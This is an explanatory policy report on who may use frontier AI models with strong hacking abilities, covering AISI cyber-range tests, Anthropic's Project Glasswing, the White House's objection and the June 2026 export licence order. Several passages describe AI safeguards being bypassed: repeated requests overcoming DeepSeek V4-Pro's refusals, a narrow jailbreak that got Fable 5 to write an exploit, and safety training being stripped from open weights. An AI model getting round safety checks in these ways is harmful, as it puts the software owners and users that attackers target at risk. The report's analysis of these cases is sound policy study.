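# How governments control which domestic actors may access dangerous AI capabilities

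## What is being controlled, who wants it, and the tools a government has

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems have capabilities that a government does not want every company, agency or person in its country to have. In 2026, governments focused most on the ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Controlling domestic access means deciding who in the country may use such a system, in which version and on what terms. Sometimes a government office decides, but often the company that developed the model or a cloud provider that rents it out does. Whoever decides is the gatekeeper, and a private body that carries out a government's access decisions is an intermediary.

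The same AI model can be useful or dangerous depending on who uses it. A bank can use it to find and repair flaws in its own payment software, while a thief can use it to find ways into that software. If the gatekeeper refuses both, the bank stays exposed to any thief who finds a comparable model elsewhere. If it serves both, it helps the thief attack the bank, so someone has to distinguish legitimate users from malicious ones.

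### One measurement of the danger

The clearest public measure comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability reached so far. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines for an exercise called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to the network and a standard kit of hacking tools. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), it must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, which involve scouting the network, exploiting weaknesses, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

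Claude Mythos Preview, which the American developer Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the simulated attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network had no human defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it had already been given access to.

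Other models followed quickly. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the attack in 2 of 10 runs by the end of April. In May, Mythos Preview reached 6 of 10 and GPT-5.5 reached 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). With only ten runs each, chance could explain much of those differences. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts, TechInformed reported, and its developer, Moonshot AI, then published the model for anyone to download. Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models on a separate set of 41 exploit-writing tasks, where it never gained full control of a target and they did so in 20, The Decoder reported.

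AISI has since moved to a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route through it. Its builders spent five months designing, building and securing it, and a model solved it the first time they used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that, in the results AISI published on 1 December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

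Several features of the test make that result a weaker forecast of real break-ins. A router error let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they started deeper in it than AISI had intended. No security team was watching, and AISI had turned off a built-in Windows protection because it conflicted with the simulation. AISI still considers its findings a lower bound, because larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results. The deputy technology chief of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but that the newest models could perhaps already compromise some British company networks unaided.

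AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which is the test condition that matters most for questions of access. Ordinary subscribers do not get that version, but a thief who stole the model could have it, and a customer whom the developer trusts may get something close to it. Controlling access therefore involves deciding which version each user gets, as well as who can use the model at all.

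Developers also set their own thresholds. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Zero Energy looks much like the second condition, since AISI gave the models only an objective.

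Attackers have so far used less advanced capabilities than those shown in the laboratory. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The attackers exploited only known flaws, but they could work faster and more persistently, at low cost. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in a speech covered by The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* that organisations have tolerated old weaknesses for years and that attackers can now find them in bulk.

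### Who wants access

Each claimant can benefit both from having the model and from someone else not having it. The size of each benefit varies widely among claimants.

The sharpest conflict involves the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. An intruder can use a flaw only until somebody repairs it, so an agency that breaks into foreign networks has a reason to want the best flaw-finding model for itself, and some reason to keep it from the companies that would patch what it finds. But the state's own networks run much of the same software, and keeping flaws secret can leave them exposed too. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, both breaks into foreign networks and defends British ones. It is building frontier AI into its analysis of intelligence data, for translation and for searching very large collections, and it plans a national defence system in which AI agents protect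 energy, water and health services, according to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*. A military similarly wants help planning operations against an enemy's networks and protection for its own communications and weapons.

Civilian agencies mostly want AI to fix security vulnerabilities. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (ITPro) reported that two British pilot schemes used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities across government systems. A tax office or health ministry benefits from keeping the model from criminals but gains nothing from keeping it from other defenders.

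Large firms have reported the strongest results so far. According to R&D World, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found, and the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs. Both had access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted programme for selected partners. Companies with access also benefit commercially when their competitors are excluded. SpecterOps, an American security firm, advertises its place in the first cohort of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme and says that it builds what it learns there into a product it sells. This is self-promotion, but it shows that access has commercial value.

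A small firm gets some of this benefit indirectly, because when Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who uses Firefox is safer. But nobody else is likely to check the software that a small firm wrote for itself, and the firm may have no security staff to check it by hand. Exclusion hurts the firm most in securing that software, and the firm gains little when others are excluded unless it sells security services.

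Independent researchers want to check developers' claims, and some safety research requires access to the model itself, not just its answers. They also worry that a researcher who depends on a developer for early access may hesitate to publish results that embarrass the developer.

Foreign nationals living in the country include engineers at AI companies, bank staff and university scientists. Access lets them do their jobs. The argument for excluding them is that knowledge, or the model itself, might reach another government. Much of the burden of excluding them falls on their employers, who must separate staff by nationality.

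### Weights, hosted access and open weights

The claimants can get the AI capabilities they compete for in two different forms. The first is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. These are stored in files, and anyone who has the files and enough computing power can run the model without its developer.

With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines or a cloud provider's, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can record, screen or refuse each request, or close the account. OpenAI says that, for Astra, accounts it assesses as higher risk get a model that refuses a wider range of cyber requests, and that its monitoring considers more context for high-risk users. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one in twelve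 still got past Astra's own refusals, though other layers of the system may catch some of those.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the benefits for users, who can run the model privately without sending data to a provider, adapt it to their own work, and rely on a version that nobody can alter or retire. But the developer loses control of the model, because users can also copy and share the files, run them unmonitored, and strip out the safeguards. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is often easy to undo for someone who has the weights. In AISI's tests, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but repeating the request a few times was enough to make it comply.

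This is why only hosted access can be withdrawn. A developer can end a user's access by closing the account, but it cannot recall copies of weights it has published. A user who loses access still knows about any flaws they have already found, and withdrawal works only if the weights stay where the developer put them.

### The tools

A licensing requirement makes an activity unlawful without the government's permission, which it may grant, refuse or tie to conditions. The US Commerce Department can impose an export licensing requirement on a single company by sending it a private notice, known as an "is-informed" letter. US law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"), so export licensing can govern what a developer shows its own foreign employees.

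In a pre-release review, government testers examine a model before customers get it. An American order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary version, in which developers give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which are organisations that may use it before general release. Thirty days is a long time in this industry, where one leading laboratory's frontier releases were a median of 49 days apart in the first part of 2026, according to a tracker cited by R&D World.

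An approved list limits use of a model to the organisations it names. Under verified-user tiers, users who apply and prove their identity and purpose get a version that refuses fewer requests than the one available to the general public.

A procurement ban stops government bodies from buying or using a product but does not restrict private customers. The US Commerce Department and Navy, for instance, have blocked DeepSeek on government-issued devices. A supply chain risk designation is a more formal US version, a finding that lets agencies bar a supplier's products from government work.

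Physical custody is the oldest tool. The state, or a guardian it appoints, keeps the dangerous object locked up and releases it only with proper authorization. This works better for warheads and vials of virus than for model weights, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original file in place, so the guard may not notice the theft.

Developers were experimenting with limits on access before governments took much interest. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) gives its reasons, which included the risk of fake news and impersonation by email. Over nine months OpenAI released four sizes of the model, ending with the largest, which anyone could download. Meanwhile, it and outside partners looked for misuse and found little. OpenAI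 called this staged release, a term that now usually means giving a model to a few users first and to wider groups later. Staged release depends on the developer keeping control of the weights between stages. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion in hosted form, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). In *Structured access* (2022), Shevlane argued that developers should keep the model rather than eventually release it openly, let users interact with it at arm's length, and prevent them from modifying it to escape the restrictions. He thought cloud services were the best way to do this.

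### Six questions to ask of any arrangement

1. Is there a single source of supply? If one developer has the only capable model, one decision settles who gets it. On AISI's 32-step attack, Mythos Preview held that position for about three weeks after its announcement.

2. How soon will substitutes exist? They may come from a rival developer or as open weights, which the NCSC expects to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. Users might also rebuild a restricted tool. In October 2026 AISI published tests of whether coding agents can re-create biological AI tools from limited published information, and of what that means for controls on access to the originals.

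3. Can the gatekeeper tell who the user is? A verified account does not guarantee a verified person at the keyboard. Besides cheap open models, the NCSC found attackers using illegal resellers of access to hosted ones.

4. Can the gatekeeper watch the use and withdraw it? Hosted access makes both possible, but somebody still has to read the warnings and act on them in time.

5. Does the gatekeeper have lawful authority and published criteria? Without legal power it depends on the consent of those it means to restrain. Without published criteria an applicant can neither prepare a case nor contest a refusal. The American order of June 2026 is open to both doubts, as its review is voluntary and its threshold rests on a classified benchmark.

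6. Does the gatekeeper stand outside the contest between the claimants? An intelligence agency that wants to exploit flaws is an awkward judge of who may look for them, and so is a developer whose applicants are also its customers, rivals or critics. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing theirs after an unflattering report.

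## Project Glasswing: a company's list of approved users and the White House's objection

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it planned to give only a limited group of organisations access to the model, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. The company later explained in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that this would give defenders some time to fix their systems before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. Anthropic chose the users itself, but the government's part in the choice grew over the following two months.

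### Who got access, and for what

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which the announcement does not name. Anthropic later said the whole group numbered about 50.

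Anthropic's stated criterion for the additional members was that they "build or maintain critical software infrastructure". It gave no scoring method and no route of appeal, and it invited applications only from maintainers of open-source software. There is a sensible case for starting with makers and maintainers of critical software, since a repair to Windows or the Linux kernel protects everyone who runs it. But CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and a competitor left off the list had no published standard it could use to argue for inclusion.

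Partners could use the model on their own code and on open-source code. Anthropic expected them to search for vulnerabilities, test compiled programs without seeing the source code, secure laptops and other devices, and carry out penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The announcement does not list any forbidden uses. Partners could access the model only as a hosted service, either from Anthropic or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These three cloud companies therefore belonged to the programme and also sold access to the model.

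Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. The company also promised a public report within 90 days, and suggested that an independent body drawn from business and government might eventually be the best place for such work.

Anthropic limited access to a list of approved users because it could not yet reliably block harmful requests. In its first progress report on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing a model of this class.

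### What the partners found, and how much they fixed

Mozilla's 271 fixes in Firefox 150 are the easiest result to check, because Mozilla owns the code and published the repairs. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla as saying that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla also said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. The gain was in speed and quantity. These results are evidence about the model more than about the partner list, since Anthropic's May report lists Mozilla among the outside testers.

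Anthropic reported that after about a month its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, with most partners finding hundreds each. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical, and its team thought there were fewer false alarms than human testers would raise. Anthropic compiled these figures from the partners' own reports. It did not give a total for how many vulnerabilities had been fixed, and it withheld most details because the industry customarily waits 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch, before publishing a flaw.

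The May report gives figures for each stage of a separate effort, Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had examined 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 of those were high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical bugs to maintainers, and 75 of those had been patched.

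That is 14%, though many of the reports were only weeks old. A high or critical bug took two weeks to patch on average, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. The security writer Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it while withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right, the list kept less capability from other users than Anthropic claimed. Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack, which is evidence that it is better at carrying out attacks but does not settle whether it is better at finding vulnerabilities.

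In October Anthropic published a much larger count: at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities that partners found in their systems between April and July. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), Anthropic surveyed its partners and drew on 33 reports, in which organisations had classified their findings in different ways. The programme nominally had roughly 200 organisations by then, so about one in six is represented. Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times greater. That guess is only reasonable if the partners who did not report resemble those who did, and a partner with few findings may be less likely to answer a survey.

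Fewer than half of the organisations said how many flaws they had patched. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports over 9,300 patches so far, about 7% of the combined total of 129,000 flaws from partners and 5,500 from Anthropic's open-source scans. The true share is probably higher because so many partners did not report their patches, but it cannot be calculated from these figures.

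An outside count by VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers exploit, looks worse. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that only 217 of 37,966 entries in Anthropic's public ledger of open-source findings were marked "fixed" on 2 November. That 0.6% rate is a poor measure of the partners' work because the ledger leaves out the code they own. The total also seems to include unchecked claims, since VulnCheck traces it back to May's figure of 23,019, which was the model's own tally before review.

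VulnCheck's other evidence is harder to dismiss. The ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings between early September and early November but only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. VulnCheck also found it odd that Anthropic's claimed rate of true findings had risen to 94.2% while duplicates accumulated. According to the notes to Anthropic's ledger (2026), the rate counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers decline to fix as true findings, which partly explains the discrepancy.

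Large partners that own their code can fix it themselves, as Mozilla did within weeks. Volunteer maintainers have to read each report, check whether it is correct and write the patch, and they have no more time for this when reports arrive faster. Access to the model therefore helps most when the user also has engineers to act on the results.

### The unauthorised use

People outside the list used Mythos Preview almost at once. Bloomberg News reported in April that a small group in a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release. It cited a person familiar with the matter and documents its reporters had seen. On 22 April, about two weeks after the launch, Anthropic said it was investigating the report, which concerned an outside vendor's systems. Anthropic had found no evidence that the activity reached beyond its vendors or affected its own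 systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*.

The programme continued after the incident, and Anthropic still planned to enlarge it. But the incident gave officials a concrete reason to worry about the expansion. It also showed that more places need guarding than a list of approved organisations includes, because contractors and suppliers can have access too.

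### The objection of late April

Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 companies and organisations to its list of approved users, for a total of about 120. On the night of Wednesday 29 April, an administration official, speaking anonymously about private conversations, confirmed that the White House had told the company it disagreed. The Wall Street Journal reported the story first, and Lowenkron and Anderson reported the confirmation for Bloomberg in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*.

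One of the administration's two concerns was security. More users meant more chances for misuse, and the forum group had already gained access. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic's Mythos Expansion* adds that Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, at the end of March, which raised doubts about how well the company could protect sensitive material.

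Officials' other concern was that serving 120 organisations would leave too little computing power for the government's own use. Every request to a hosted model occupies chips in a data centre, and when demand exceeds capacity, users wait or the provider rations access. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, was already using the model, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

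Anthropic denied the second point. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. The spokesperson added that the company was holding "collaborative conversations" with the government about bringing in more parties. Neither side gave figures for capacity or demand in these accounts, so an outsider cannot tell who was right. Security Boulevard reported, however, that Anthropic was still assembling the extra computing supply it had arranged.

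The White House's two concerns, leaks and capacity, call for different remedies. To reduce the risk of leaks, the government can ask for stricter security from each new member, or for fewer members. A contract that reserves enough capacity for government would resolve the other concern without excluding anyone. The capacity argument also made the White House a competing customer, because it was asking a supplier to turn away hospitals, utilities or banks so that its own agencies would get better service. There may be good reasons to give an intelligence agency priority, but they are unrelated to whether the 70 organisations could be trusted.

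### What power did the White House have?

The press accounts of the White House's objection cite no statute, order or licence condition. They report that officials told Anthropic they disagreed with its plan. On that evidence, the objection was a request, and Anthropic could lawfully have gone ahead.

Anthropic had strong reasons not to defy the White House. The Defense Department had designated the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Anthropic was fighting the department in court. Meanwhile, the White House was drafting an executive action that might let other agencies work around the designation and buy Anthropic's models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, earlier in April. A company that hopes for relief from one part of a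 government will think hard before defying another, even without a threat.

Jessica Tillipman, who works on procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that "regulating by contract" gives great power to whichever agency negotiates the contract, and that the contract's terms then become the administration's policy in practice. She was discussing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The pressure over Mythos was even less formal, because the White House was trying to influence whom Anthropic served, and no contract is known to have covered that.

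The one real advantage of informal pressure is speed. The White House could object within weeks of the launch, while Congress would have needed far longer to pass a licensing law. By the end of April OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same simulated attack as Mythos Preview, so a slow procedure might have produced a ruling only after Mythos Preview had lost its monopoly. The disadvantage for the 70 organisations was that they had no written decision to contest and no official to whom they could show that their security was good enough.

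Later in June the government did invoke a legal power, using export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### The expansion of 2 June

Anthropic's published figures suggest that the White House's objection held back the expansion for about a month. On 22 May the company still reported approximately 50 partners and said it would work with the American and allied governments to add more. On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations, more than twice the number the White House had opposed adding.

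Anthropic's announcement did not mention the dispute. It said the expansion followed "several weeks of close collaboration" with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. The administration may have dropped its objection, or it may have won a say in the choice of members and the security terms. Anthropic may instead have needed the month of May to vet applicants. Its later practice best fits the explanation that the administration won a say. In August it said it had made further additions to Glasswing in collaboration with the US government, and when new access tiers replaced the programme in October, it said it would review applicants for the least restricted tier together with the government, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

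Anthropic explained its choices more fully in June than in April. The new organisations were based in more than 15 countries and included providers of power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors that were poorly represented in the first group. Many were vendors whose code other organisations rely on. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before it got access. The number of people an attack could affect is a usable test of importance, but Anthropic made the estimates itself and did not name the new members in the announcement.

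### How much a longer list adds to the risk

The security objection depends on how fast the danger grows with the number of members. Suppose that each organisation independently has the same chance *p* of a leak during the programme, where a leak means that an unauthorised person gets to use the model. The chance that all *n* organisations avoid a leak is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

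| Organisations | At least one leak, if *p* = 0.1% | If *p* = 1% | If *p* = 5% | Average number of leaks, if *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% | 92.3% | 0.5 |
| 120 | 11.3% | 70.1% | 99.8% | 1.2 |
| 200 | 18.1% | 86.6% | over 99.9% | 2.0 |

The 1% figure is an assumption, and the other columns show how much the result depends on it. If the typical member's risk is 0.1%, a group of 200 organisations is less likely to have a leak than a group of 50 at 1%. Security requirements for new members can therefore matter more than how many are admitted. The table also assumes that leaks at different organisations are independent, which is doubtful. One failure at a shared vendor can expose every organisation that uses it, which makes leaks rarer than the table implies but larger when they happen.

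The table also rests on the assumption that only the first leak matters. That is right for stolen weights, but Glasswing partners had hosted access, so the harm from each leak depends on how long Anthropic takes to notice an intruder and cut them off. The average number of leaks is therefore a better measure of risk. It rises in proportion to the number of members, so the 200th member adds as much risk as the first.

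Each added defender also brings a benefit to weigh against this. The first 50 partners found an average of about 200 high or critical flaws each in roughly a month. The 33 reports behind the October figure average about 3,900 verified flaws of all severities. These averages hide huge differences between, say, Microsoft and a water company, but Microsoft will never scan the water company's own software. So the benefits of new members mostly add up, provided that they repair the flaws they find, since a list of unrepaired flaws would mainly be useful to attackers.

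At *p* = 1%, and with hosted access, adding a member does more good than harm if the harm from a leak would be less than 100 times the benefit of that member's repairs. Nobody has measured either quantity, but the comparison explains how Anthropic and the White House could disagree in good faith about the same 70 organisations. Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so each month without repairs was a serious loss and the secret would not last long. An official who thought the lead would last longer, or who pictured a leak to a hostile state, would estimate far greater harm from a leak.

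A hand-picked list would not work for long under either view. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. With 100,000 users, even a one-in-10,000 chance of a leak from each would produce ten leaks on average. At that scale a gatekeeper has to limit what approved users can do with the model. Anthropic moved towards this in August, when it let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a tool that returns findings and suggested patches but gives no direct access to the model.

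## The June 2026 licence order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, a week after enlarging Project Glasswing, Anthropic released one new model as two products, in an attempt to serve far more people than any list of approved users could include. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 had much heavier safeguards, and anyone could use it. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either product, and Anthropic switched both off for all its customers. The order lasted 18 days.

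### From launch to shutdown

Only safeguards kept Fable 5 users from the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the most important ones, classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check an exchange as it happens and block it if it looks like a harmful hacking task. Anthropic set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past the classifiers would reach only this "safety margin", where the model's help is of little use to an attacker.

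Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden cyber abilities. Anthropic thought someone would probably find one eventually, and said no developer could yet prevent every narrower bypass.

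Researchers at Amazon found a narrower one. They prompted Fable 5 in a way that led it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and was among the first Glasswing partners. The researchers' report reached the government.

The two sides disagree about what followed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that the technique turned up minor flaws that other public models could also find. Neither of the company's two posts mentions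 a request to withdraw the model.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for sending the models to any country or releasing them to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the letter, says he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He did cite officials' fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but the letter gave no evidence for it.

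Anthropic disabled both models within hours and left its older ones running. AISI lost access while it was still evaluating the disabled models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

### What changed by the end of June

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and the two sides then talked daily. The clearest technical result of the talks was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to catch the technique described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. It also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often than the old one.

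The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". Outsiders have only the company's word for this. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that administration officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, their weakness is unlikely to have been the whole reason for the order.

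Anthropic also tested other models and reported that many less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities Fable 5 had found. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. If those tests are right, the bypass gave attackers no capability they could not already get from other commercial models.

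That does not fully answer the government's worry. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so an official could treat any hole in the safeguards as a warning that another might follow, even if nothing dangerous had come through yet. Anthropic replies that the bypass reached only the safety margin, which exists to absorb such failures. How reassuring that is depends on how much harder it is to reach the dangerous abilities from there, and neither side published a measurement of this.

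Anthropic also made new commitments to the government. It promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with its own engineers working beside the government's testers. It would also report serious jailbreaks quickly, share its threat reports before publication and set aside computing power for government research. When Lutnick first relaxed the order, he cited a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Axios said it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had met the government's concerns.

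Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter on 26 June. Anthropic could then provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. The annex covered more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners at the government's request, without a licence order.

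The second letter did not restore access to Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That sequence makes more sense if Commerce was worried about who was using Mythos 5, and not only about the bypass. Semafor reported American concern that Anthropic had released Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly a reference to a South Korean telecommunications company. A list of approved American institutions addresses that concern in a way that a better classifier on Fable 5 would not.

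On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. He cited an evaluation of the models' current "diversion risks", meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). He gave no test that other developers could apply to their own models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

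| Period in 2026 | Foreign persons for whom Anthropic needed a licence | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | None | The public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | All | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | For Fable 5, all; for Mythos 5, all except staff of the listed institutions and of Anthropic | No customers | More than 100 listed American institutions, as Anthropic reconnected them |
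| From 1 July | None | The public, worldwide | Approved American organisations, with others to follow |

The last row shows that the government kept influence even when Anthropic no longer needed a licence for anyone. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, would get Mythos 5 back.

### How a rule about foreigners reached Americans

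The order of 12 June did not bar American citizens in the United States from using Fable 5. They lost access because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic, by its own account, had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

A user's location does not show whether they are a foreign person under the export regulations. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulations count as foreign any individual who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, and any organisation incorporated elsewhere. An Indian engineer living in Seattle on a work visa is therefore a foreign person, but would not be if she held a green card. Blocking connections from abroad would have left her with access and shut out Americans who were travelling.

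A rushed identity check would not have solved the problem either. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them were foreign and the check caught 99%, a million would still have got through, and on Commerce's reading, giving each of them access could have been an unlicensed export. A company facing criminal penalties for such mistakes will switch the service off.

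That explanation is weaker for Mythos 5. It had few customers, all organisations known to Anthropic, and Anthropic could in principle have asked each one to stop its foreign staff from using the model. But the customers would have needed time to work out which employees were foreign, and the order also barred Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom may have been needed to keep the model running. Rozenshtein pointed out that a ban on foreign employees might exclude some of the researchers who could fix the problem that worried the government.

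The second letter replaced the sorting by nationality with a list of institutions. A Canadian engineer at a listed bank could use Mythos 5, while an American citizen at an unlisted water company could not. The American lacked access because Anthropic had decided to restore the model only to institutions the government had approved, not because export law required it. In practice, a measure that Commerce had justified by the danger of foreign spies now determined which American organisations could use the model.

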